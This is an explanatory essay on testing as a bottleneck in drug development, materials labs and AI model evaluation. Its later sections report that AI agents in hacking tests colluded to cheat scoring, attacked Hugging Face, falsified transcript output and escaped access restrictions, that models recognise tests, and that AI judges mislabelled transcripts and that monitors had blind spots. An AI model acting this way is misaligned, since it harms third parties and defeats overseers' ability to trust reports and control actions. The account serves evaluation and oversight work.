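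The two explanations call for different remedies, since more testing can improve an app but can't give people more time to use it. A marketplace could tell them apart by prominently featuring a random selection of new apps for a week. If people installed those apps and kept using them, the apps had lacked only attention. If people tried them and soon gave up, the apps probably needed more work with users. If hardly anyone installed them, there may have been no demand, which developers could have learned from a few interviews before building the apps.

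The clinic can ask the same question on a smaller scale. If patients open the booking app and give up halfway, the clinic should watch some of them try to book. If they don't know the app exists, a poster in the waiting room will do more good than another prototype. Low demand also makes testing harder, because the app's makers can't run a useful A/B test with few visitors. They have to rely on interviews and observed tasks, which need only a few people but can't detect small improvements.

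## Laboratory experiments and clinical trials

A clinic can try out a new booking screen on one day's patients, but a company with a new drug has to spend years on experiments before doctors may prescribe it. Most drugs fail during those experiments.

### From molecule to medicine

Drug developers start with a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. They look for a molecule that acts on the target, then adjust it until it is potent, stable in the body and practical to make. In preclinical tests, they check for signs of harm in cells and animals. Phase I is the first trial in people, usually a few dozen, and mainly tests safety and dose. In Phase II, doctors test whether the drug seems to help patients. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group, and a regulator then reviews the evidence.

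In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated the time, cost and pass rate of each stage. Costs have risen since, but the estimates still show roughly where the time and money go.

| Stage | Years | Cost per attempt | Share that pass | AI's effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 | $13.5 million | 51% | Faster design |
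| Preclinical tests | 1 | $5 million | 69% | Little evidence |
| Phase I | 1.5 | $15 million | 54% | Possibly more successes |
| Phase II | 2.5 | $40 million | 34% | No clear change |
| Phase III | 2.5 | $150 million | 70% | Too early to tell |
| Regulatory review | 1.5 | $40 million | 91% | Too early to tell |

Developing a drug takes 13.5 years. If AI could find and refine a molecule instantly, the other stages would still take nine years, so by Amdahl's law development would be at most 1.5 times as fast. It would save a smaller share of the money, because this stage accounts for about a quarter of what companies spend, including on failures, for each drug that reaches the market.

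### Twenty trial places a year

The number of molecules a drug company can put into trials limits how many drugs it can develop, much as the number of visitors limits a website's A/B tests. Suppose a company can put 20 molecules a year into trials and 10% of them become drugs, so it gets two drugs a year. If it had ten times as many candidates to choose from but the 20 it chose were no better, it would still get two. If the success rate rose to 15%, it would get three.

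The effect of a better pass rate also depends on which phase improves. With Paul and colleagues' pass rates, about 12% of the molecules that enter Phase I become drugs. A company could raise that by half by increasing the Phase I pass rate from 54% to 81%, or the Phase II rate from 34% to 51%. Improving the Phase I rate is more expensive, because about 16 of every 20 molecules would go on to Phase II instead of 11, and most of them would still fail there. A company that could afford only 11 Phase II trials a year would get no extra drugs from a better Phase I rate, though it would need fewer Phase I trials to fill its Phase II places.

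### Proteins that bind

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes small proteins that GPT-6.2 designed to attach to five human target proteins. Many medicines work by attaching to a target protein. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the designs and found evidence of binding in 35, or 10.9%. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, 18 of the 35 bound to a protein called IL-17A and only one to TrkA.

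Four of the five targets also appear in Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), whose targets came mostly from common benchmarks. Methods are easier to compare on well-studied targets, but a model may do worse on a protein that few people have studied.

GPT-6.2 proposed the proteins' shapes, a specialised model supplied their amino-acid sequences, and two others filtered the candidates. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a higher success rate of 19%. The two sets of targets were not identical, so the comparison is rough.

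Anthropic's results, from August, were better. Of 1,320 designs by its Claude models, 354 (27%) bound to their targets, with successes on 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic puts the typical rate at 10–15%. Claude ran the specialised design tools that experts use, so the two companies were testing different abilities. A higher success rate helps when laboratory tests are scarce, because doubling it halves the number of tests needed, on average, to find one binder.

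In OpenAI's experiment, a weak binder counted as much as a strong one. Scientists measure the strength of binding by K_D, the concentration at which a drug occupies half of its target molecules. At concentration c, the share it occupies is

c / (c + K_D).

At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, a protein occupies half of its target if its K_D is 10 nanomolar, but only 1% if its K_D is 1,000 nanomolar. OpenAI published no K_D values. Anthropic measured binding strength and reports binders with a K_D below 10 nanomolar for at least six targets.

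Even a strong binder may be useless as a medicine. It may attach to other proteins, break down within minutes, be toxic, or hold on to its target without changing what the target does. Anthropic calls designing a strong binder "just the first step" towards a drug. That step has become faster. Claude spent one or two days per session on designs that can take a specialist weeks or months, but laboratory testing still takes weeks.

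### AI-discovered drugs in trials

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) was the first analysis to suggest that AI-discovered drugs do better in early trials. It found success rates of 80–90% in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II. ProMarket describes it as a Boston Consulting Group study of about two dozen molecules, and gives the usual rates as about half in Phase I and 40% in Phase II.

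*AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, in BioSpace, reports later figures from the data company PitchBook. The success rates for AI companies are the same as in the 2024 analysis, but PitchBook compares them with industry averages of 40–65% in Phase I and 29% in Phase II. The 40% Phase II rate therefore looks encouraging here, though it looked ordinary against the average used in 2024. It also comes from very few trials. If four of ten succeeded, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%, which includes both Phase II averages.

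Chance is a less likely explanation for the Phase I result. With about 24 molecules and a success rate near 87%, the confidence interval runs from roughly 68% to 97%. PitchBook suggests that AI companies choose better targets, but that should matter most in Phase II, where a drug aimed at the wrong target fails to help patients. The 2024 paper's explanation, that AI is good at finding molecules with drug-like properties, fits the pattern better. Alternatively, a young company with only one or two drugs may be more willing than a large one to continue after a mediocre Phase I trial.

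Phase I failures do happen. IntuitionLabs reports that the software company Schrödinger stopped developing its drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths.

IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) reports that no AI-discovered drug had full approval in the United States as of October 2026. It lists rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for a fatal lung-scarring disease, as the most advanced. In a 12-week Phase II trial with 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. The result is promising, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, and Insilico still has to confirm the effect in Phase III.

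AI-discovered drugs have no real track record in Phase III trials yet, partly because people disagree about which drugs count as AI-discovered. In late 2025 Takeda reported that its psoriasis drug zasocitinib had met its main goals in two Phase III trials. Some lists of AI drugs include zasocitinib and others don't, because its discoverers relied heavily on physics-based simulation.

### Robotic laboratories

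In materials science, AI can propose far more materials than laboratories can test. Google DeepMind predicted up to 2.2 million new stable crystals in 2023, while the main database of known inorganic crystals has about 200,000 entries (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*). Before others accept a predicted material, somebody has to make a sample, confirm with X-rays that the right crystal formed, and measure whether it is useful. Other laboratories should then be able to repeat the result.

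Robots can speed up the testing itself. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic laboratory at Berkeley. AI agents proposed materials for solid batteries, and the laboratory made and tested 352 samples.

The robots need about 19 minutes to weigh out the powders for each sample, 20 minutes to mix them, and 37 minutes to grind the product and prepare it for X-rays. Heating takes 21 hours, and the two furnaces hold six samples each. The grinding station could process 34 samples in those 21 hours, nearly three times as many as the furnaces hold. The laboratory would need a sixth furnace before grinding became the bottleneck. However, people still do part of the measuring by hand, and this could become the bottleneck sooner.

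Only one of the first 75 samples proposed by the agents (1.33%) was both pure and conductive enough, compared with four of the last 75 (5.33%). Fei and colleagues describe this as roughly a fourfold increase. It is weak evidence that the agents improved, because chance alone would split five successes at least this unevenly more than a third of the time.

Robots can run far more experiments when each one needs only a small amount of liquid and a quick measurement. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein without living cells, and robots at the company Ginkgo Bioworks tested more than 36,000 of them in six rounds. The protein glows, so a machine can measure how much of it each mixture produced. The best mixture cut the cost of production by 40%. The experiment covered only one protein, and people still had to handle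 the chemicals and improve the procedures. Most such reactions produce less protein in the tiny wells that robots use than in test tubes, partly because they get less oxygen. The mixture that performs best in the wells may therefore not be the best one for a factory.

AI can also help analyze results faster. Anthropic gave Claude a contract laboratory's raw data on one compound, and Claude returned the main analysis in 23 minutes. The laboratory's own report had taken four days, although the laboratory recorded only about two minutes of hands-on work per spectrum. Most of the delay was presumably waiting, as it is in code review.

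In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend counting valid experiments and confirmed claims separately from a robot's actions, because a laboratory can raise its throughput without producing stronger evidence.

### What A-Lab made

Berkeley's first robotic laboratory, A-Lab, became the subject of a dispute over testing. Its developers reported in *Nature* in November 2023 that it had made 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software analyzed X-ray patterns to assess whether each target had formed.

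Leeman and colleagues examined the patterns and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. Different crystals can produce very similar patterns, and the software often failed to rule out known compounds. The predictions also placed each element in its own fixed positions, but in real crystals two elements often share the same positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in a mixture of their chlorides. Leeman and colleagues judged that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

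According to Chemistry World, Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, replied that a person could analyse the samples better but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. This is a fair description of the experiment but a weak defence of the results, since a laboratory that misidentifies its products hasn't finished testing them.

In a later correction to the paper, *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They re-analysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes; the other four were inconclusive. They also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. This leaves 36 successes from 57 targets.

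The critics were largely right about novelty. The re-analysis, which outside reviewers assessed, supports A-Lab's claim that it made what it set out to make in most cases. But X-rays alone sometimes can't show whether two elements share positions, so settling individual cases may require other tests. The robots finished their work in 17 days, and it took about two years to establish what they had made.

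### The paper MIT disowned

For a while, the best evidence that AI moves scientists from generating ideas to judging them was a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described 1,018 scientists at the materials laboratory of an unnamed American company. With an AI tool, they supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and product innovation rose by 17%. According to the paper, the tool automated 57% of the work of generating ideas, and the scientists spent more time judging its suggestions. The most productive scientists supposedly nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little, apparently because the best could tell which suggestions were promising.

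Prominent economists praised the paper, and many people cited it. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. MIT did not explain what it had found, citing privacy rules.

These figures are no longer reliable evidence. The fall from 44% more materials to 17% more product innovation resembles the shrinking gains in Demirer and colleagues' GitHub data, but it can't count as a second example. The claim that good judgement determines which scientists benefit from AI also loses its main support. MIT's announcement doesn't show that either idea is false. Chen and Stratton found that software firms moved labour from coding to review, and something similar may be happening in science. But furnace capacity could just as well be what limits a laboratory's output, and scientists' judgement would then help mainly in choosing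 which samples to put in the furnaces.

### What sets the pace

A simulation can replace an experiment if it includes everything that affects the result and has already been checked against similar experiments. Few simulations in biology meet that standard. OpenAI's 322 designs had all passed a computer filter before Onava made them, and about nine in ten still showed no sign of binding. The filter was probably worth using, because unfiltered designs might have done much worse, but it could not replace the lab test. A-Lab's predictions left out disorder, so running the same kind of simulation on more compounds would have repeated the error.

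Trials in people are further from being replaced, since nobody can yet simulate a whole patient well enough to show that a drug will help. A company can shorten a trial by measuring a proxy such as lung capacity, which can change within 12 weeks, instead of survival, which may take years to measure. But a drug may improve the proxy without helping patients live longer.

Money can speed up clinical testing by paying for more hospitals, more patients and several trials at once, but it can't make a slow disease progress faster. Pfizer and BioNTech had the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020 and emergency authorisation for their vaccine in the United States that December. They overlapped stages that companies usually run one after another, and started manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccine worked. The disease was also spreading so fast that about 43,000 volunteers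 produced the 170 cases needed for the final analysis within months. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia could have just as much money and still take many years, because dementia develops slowly.

Regulatory review also takes time, but it accounts for only 1.5 of the 13.5 years that Paul and colleagues give for developing a drug, so instant approval would shorten the process by about 11%. Regulators have more influence through the trials they require, such as whether they accept a proxy measure or insist on evidence that patients live longer. Anthropic, which has an incentive to emphasise what its models can do, acknowledges that many aspects of speeding up drug development depend more on policy and operations than on scientific capability.

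## Evaluating AI models before release

Testing a general-purpose AI model is less narrowly defined than a drug trial, which tests one molecule against one disease. The model can write code, advise patients and run a company's servers, so its developer first has to choose which of many possible harms to test for.

### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose the clinic wants an AI agent to run its appointment book, and the developer of a new model wants to know whether an agent built on it would delete patients' records without permission. This question is about what the model tends to do, which Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes from what a model is able to do. Developers need to test both. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outside groups test abilities such as hacking and tendencies such as deception.

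The developer begins by defining the behaviour to test for. An agent might merge the records of two patients with the same name, and somebody has to decide whether that counts as deletion. The scarce resource is the time of people who know how clinics keep records and what happens when a clinic loses one.

Engineers then spend a lot of time building the tasks. They need a simulated clinic with invented patients, and situations where deleting a record would be an easy way to finish a job. If the agent can't finish within the rules, it may look for a way around them, so Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) tells evaluators to confirm that every task has a solution.

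Next, testers try to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. A low score might only mean the model had poor tools or too few attempts. Elicitation takes computing power and time. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 and thought more elicitation would have raised the scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. To measure a dangerous ability such as hacking, testers also remove safeguards that would normally block it, which can make the test riskier than ordinary use.

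Developers can interpret an AI agent's score by comparing it with people's scores on the same tasks. If a clinic's trained receptionists wrongly delete one record in 500 and the agent wrongly deletes one in 5,000, the clinic may be better off with the agent. To measure the human error rate, developers have to pay people to do the tasks, such as receptionists for clinic records or expert programmers for software.

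Interpreting evaluation results takes experienced researchers, and even they may disagree. In October 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports significant uncertainty among researchers at both organisations.

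Outsiders should check the developer's testing, because the developer has an interest in a good result. They need access to the model, the test records and the staff who ran the tests, all of which the developer controls.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent gets through every test without wrongly deleting a record. The developer would like to claim that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

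(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With p = 1/10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 47,000 in total. If the grader records no failures but misses half of them on average, the developer needs about 60,000.

Running the trials may be easier than reviewing them. If each trial takes an hour, 1,000 copies of the agent can finish 30,000 trials in 30 hours. A person who spent ten minutes reading each transcript, the record of what an agent wrote and did, would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

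Even 30,000 trials without a failure show only that a model probably fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If a billion people each used the model once a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean 100,000 failures a day. To show that the model fails less than once a day across all those users, the developer would need three billion trials without a failure.

The trials must also be representative, resembling real uses in the right proportions. Suppose one real use in 1,000 is of a kind that no test includes. The model might fail in all of those uses, so the overall failure rate could be 11 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. More trials of the same kinds can't bring the upper limit on the failure rate below 10 in 10,000. If a model has a billion users, they are bound to give it cases that no test sampled, and some of them will be trying to make it fail.

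Published failure rates can also understate how often failures occur in practice. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which is Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. Automated monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions and being clearly dishonest in less than 0.0002%. A completion is a single response, and an agent may produce hundreds in one task. At a rate of 0.01% per completion, about 10% of tasks with 1,000 completions would include at least one such act, if the acts were independent. The published rates also exclude any acts the monitoring did not detect.

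Evaluators can learn more from fewer trials by choosing situations in which failure is likely. Anthropic recreated parts of a serious incident with Claude Mythos 5 in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in roughly 30%. Fewer than 20 runs of each model are enough to detect a difference that large, according to the formula for A/B tests. But such a test measures the failure rate in only one situation. Somebody has to think of that situation before it causes an incident, and the developer still has to estimate how often it arises.

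### Why better models are harder to test

If a model fails most of the tasks in a hacking test, its developer can argue that it isn't capable enough to do much damage. Once a model passes nearly all of them, the test is saturated and shows only the minimum the model can do. The developer must then build a harder test or rely on safeguards and the model's good behaviour, which are more difficult to measure. A new test may soon be saturated too, as the quick rise in scores on SWE-Bench Pro shows.

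Harder tests usually have longer tasks. METR summarises a model's ability as its time horizon, the time a person needs for a software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed this horizon doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year.

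Comparing models with people becomes expensive at that pace. Suppose an evaluator has 50 tasks of eight hours each, and pays three people $100 an hour each to do every task. That costs $120,000. If the tasks become eight times as long each year to keep up with the models, the same comparison costs $960,000 a year later and about $7.7 million the year after that. By then each task takes a person about three months, and the model being tested may be out of date before the human results are ready.

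*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America describes the human times for the longer tasks as estimates. Estimating saves months of work, but if the estimates are 50% too high, the time horizon will be too. Open-ended tasks also add work, because a person with good judgement has to score the answers.

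Models can also recognise a test, and the result may then show only how the model behaves when it believes it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this as one of the main limitations of testing a finished model. A model might behave better than it would in real use because it expects someone to check, or more harmfully because it has concluded that nothing around it is real. In Anthropic's simulated incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the 30% rate implies for real systems.

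More realistic tests would help, but they take engineers' time. The most realistic ones run on real websites and systems, where a failure can hurt someone.

### Tests that did harm

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety. Between July 7 and July 13, about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had put in separate environments, used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack, most often to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

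The agents also made the evidence less reliable by deliberately falsifying output in more than 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were all easy to notice, but evaluators depend on transcripts to work out what happened.

Greenblatt, citing a presentation by OpenAI, reports that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. The main model in the attack was an internal one, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, dated July 9. Even a good pre-release test of that one model could not have revealed most of what was happening that week.

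OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. In August it found a fourth, about seven months after it happened. The same outside partner had built the exercises in all four incidents. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic had usually reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the tests had finished.

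The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate incident on August 4. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions.

Anthropic paused outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused higher-risk training tasks for several weeks, and some were still suspended at the end of August. It resumed testing with stronger isolation and monitoring that can stop an agent during a run. Outside partners must now check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation and tell the model exactly what is off limits. These precautions take evaluators' time, and the pauses reduced testing capacity when Anthropic had the most to learn.

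Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet it could see was a simulation. By September 9, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief and that the models had been reckless. It acknowledged that it had seen no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its checks before release. It had never tested the models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

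On October 9 Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions, this time during internal use as well as evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude got around access restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic notified the agencies and the White House. It judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the earlier incidents.

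A Korean summary of that report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), says that Anthropic turned off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring. This makes the tests safer but less like real use. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures. But users give agents vague tasks every day, so a model that behaves well only under careful instructions isn't ready for them.

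### A shortage of checkers

The most direct evidence that a developer was short of checking capacity comes from Anthropic's training. Models practise on automatically scored tasks, and a faulty task can reward cheating. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing these tasks faster than it could vet them, and people had to judge each one that its software flagged. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use. The pause is an example of Goldratt's principle of making everything else fit in with the constraint. More staff alone might not have been enough, because Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

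Outside evaluators are even scarcer, and until recently most worked off-site. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside testers had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. Apollo Research proposes putting evaluators inside the company, partly because access to a model doesn't reveal how the company monitors its internal agents or responds to warnings. These evaluators, whom OpenAI calls "embedded assessors", work on the developer's premises and can talk to its staff.

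Several of the 2026 arrangements have published terms.

| Evaluators | People and time | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at four developers | One-month window | Risks from agents used inside the companies |
| METR and Redwood Research, at OpenAI | Three people, six days on site | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack |
| METR, on Anthropic's hacking incidents | Eight weeks, with an option to extend | Independent investigation |
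| METR, inside Anthropic | Six people | Risk assessments |
| Apollo Research, inside OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert control |
| Transluce, inside OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |

These teams are small for the amount of material. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific (2026), which reposted their report. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts. Reading them all on site would have meant about 72 per person per day. The agreement also excluded questions such as whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, though METR took no payment for the investigation.

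Evaluators had more access in the earlier pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR assessed the companies' use of agents over a month instead of testing one model before its release.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced in October, goes further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the access "employee-like" and requires evaluators to have expertise and hold no equity in the company. METR publishes its own conclusions, but Anthropic can require some redactions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. In the October assessment of AI research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,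 because that evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. Readers must trust METR's judgement on points they can't check, but this is better than trusting only Anthropic's.

In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilots appear much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of the promise. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, a useful protection that Apollo Research's *A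 Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower task, reviewing whether OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

Anthropic's September report on its incidents mentions seven named Claude models from 2026, or about one every five weeks. At that rate, three or four new models would arrive during an assessment as long as Apollo's.

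Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, or at least $400 million a year combined. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which may make it a less convincing judge than an evaluator with no stake in the outcome.

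Evaluators have to spend part of their budget on security because they may hold confidential information about unreleased models. METR (2026) increased its security spending after attackers stole a key for using public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

No public figures seem to exist for how many people evaluate advanced models, how much evaluators spend, or how many days outsiders get to test a model before a typical release. Without these figures, it is hard to say what limits evaluation overall, though it is easier in individual cases. More staff at METR would not have let readers see the redacted evidence, but more reviewers with good judgement could have helped Anthropic clear its faulty training tasks sooner.

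### AI as the evaluator

AI can relieve part of this shortage because it can read far more than people can. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the set that contained the January case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. At five minutes per flagged transcript, one person would need about 380 years of full-time work to review them all. Anthropic reports that the scan found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

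Finding four out of four is weak evidence that the scan catches most serious incidents. A scan that catches only half of them would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), so the result can't rule out such a scan at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the scan misses fewer than 5%, Anthropic would need it to catch all 59 known incidents in a test of that size. Anthropic could plant the incidents, but they would have to be as varied as real ones, and the four it had all came from exercises by one partner.

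Monitors that work during a run may prevent more harm than searches done afterwards. In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Other monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. An AI judge can make the same mistake as the model it is judging, just as an AI code reviewer can miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code.

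An AI judge might also misreport what it sees. Case studies on Anthropic's research blog describe models that shaped an evaluation or mislabelled a transcript against the user's instructions. The researchers were looking for such failures, so the cases don't show how common they are.

Designing evaluations is harder to automate than reading transcripts. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another test of the kind of judgement that AI research needs. These results come from public models and a few kinds of task, and later models may do better.

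People also make mistakes, as Anthropic's reviewers did when they dismissed correct warnings. An evaluator needs a source of truth that doesn't depend on the model's own account. In the clinic test, the developer can compare the records before and after each run, and an AI grader can do this 30,000 times. A test of whether the agent misled a patient has no such simple comparison. Someone independent has to judge a sample of conversations without seeing the AI grader's answers, so that the developer can estimate how often the grader is wrong.

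## Decisions to release when checking is scarce

Suppose the developer of the clinic's appointment agent finishes ten models a year but has enough evaluators to test only six thoroughly. The developer can hold the other four back, release them in stages, restrict what they may do, pay for more testing, or release them untested.

Holding models back doesn't help the evaluators test more of them. Unless the developer trains fewer models or abandons some, its backlog grows by four models a year. Waiting makes more sense when the developer uses the time to improve its safeguards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it was doing this. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company had given no date for resuming its largest training run.

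In a staged release, the agent starts at a few clinics where people check its work, and more clinics get it if little goes wrong. Because the early users are part of the test, this approach works best when people notice failures quickly and can undo them. The developer could also let the agent book and move appointments but never delete a record. This leaves less to test but makes the agent less useful. Anthropic restricted Claude Sonnet 5.5 in this way in September. *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026) reports that the system limits high-risk hacking requests and passes some of them to other models.

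Releasing the model untested is cheaper and faster than arranging more testing, because new evaluators need training and access. It is especially tempting if other people will bear most of the harm when something goes wrong.

### Cheap work and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built an economic model of this temptation. In its simplest version, tasks run from i = 0, the easiest to automate, to i = 1, the hardest. The cost of having AI do task i is

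c_A(i) = i / K,

where K combines computing power with the knowledge available to AI. The cost of verifying the result is

c_H(i) = w · t(i) / S,

where w is an expert's wage, S is the expert's experience, and t(i) is how long it takes for the true outcome to become known. A programming error may show up in milliseconds and a bad investment after years. Catalini and colleagues count this delay as a cost even if the check itself takes minutes, because whoever approves the work has to answer for it until the outcome is known.

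As K grows, the cost of automation falls towards zero. The cost of verification falls more slowly, if at all, because verification depends on experience, which people gain only by doing the work or practising it. If AI takes over enough work to halve people's practice, their experience eventually halves too, and verification costs twice as much at the same wage. The paper cites a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI as a sign that this has begun.

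A firm automates a task if c_A is below the wage w. It can afford to verify the result if c_H is below B, the most it will pay for checking. These two limits divide tasks into four zones.

| Zone | Cheap to automate | Affordable to verify | Possible example at a clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Sending appointment reminders |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Advising patients whether a symptom can wait |
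| Human artisan | No | Yes | Taking blood |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Planning the clinic's next ten years |

More computing power makes more tasks cheap to automate without making them any easier to verify. If AI becomes able to write ten-year plans for clinics, that task moves into the runaway risk zone, because the clinic still has to wait ten years to find out whether the plan was good.

Catalini and colleagues measure the resulting harm as

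X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L,

where L is the amount of AI work in use, s is the share of it that people can affordably verify, and τ is how well the AI is aligned, from 0 to 1. With τ at 0.9 and half the work verified, X is 5% of all AI work. They suggest that society set a maximum for X. If the verified share then rose from 50% to 75%, the unverified share would halve, and the same maximum would allow twice as much AI work.

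### When skipping the check pays

The harm from a faulty release is an externality, a cost that falls partly on people who had no say in the decision. Suppose a developer expects to earn $50 million from a model that has a 10% chance of containing a serious fault. The fault would cause $300 million of harm, of which the developer would pay $30 million in refunds and legal costs and other people would bear $270 million. A thorough check costs $8 million and finds 80% of such faults in time to fix them.

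| | Developer's expected gain | Expected gain after all harm |
|---|---|---|
| Release unchecked | $47 million | $20 million |
| Check, then release | $41.4 million | $36 million |

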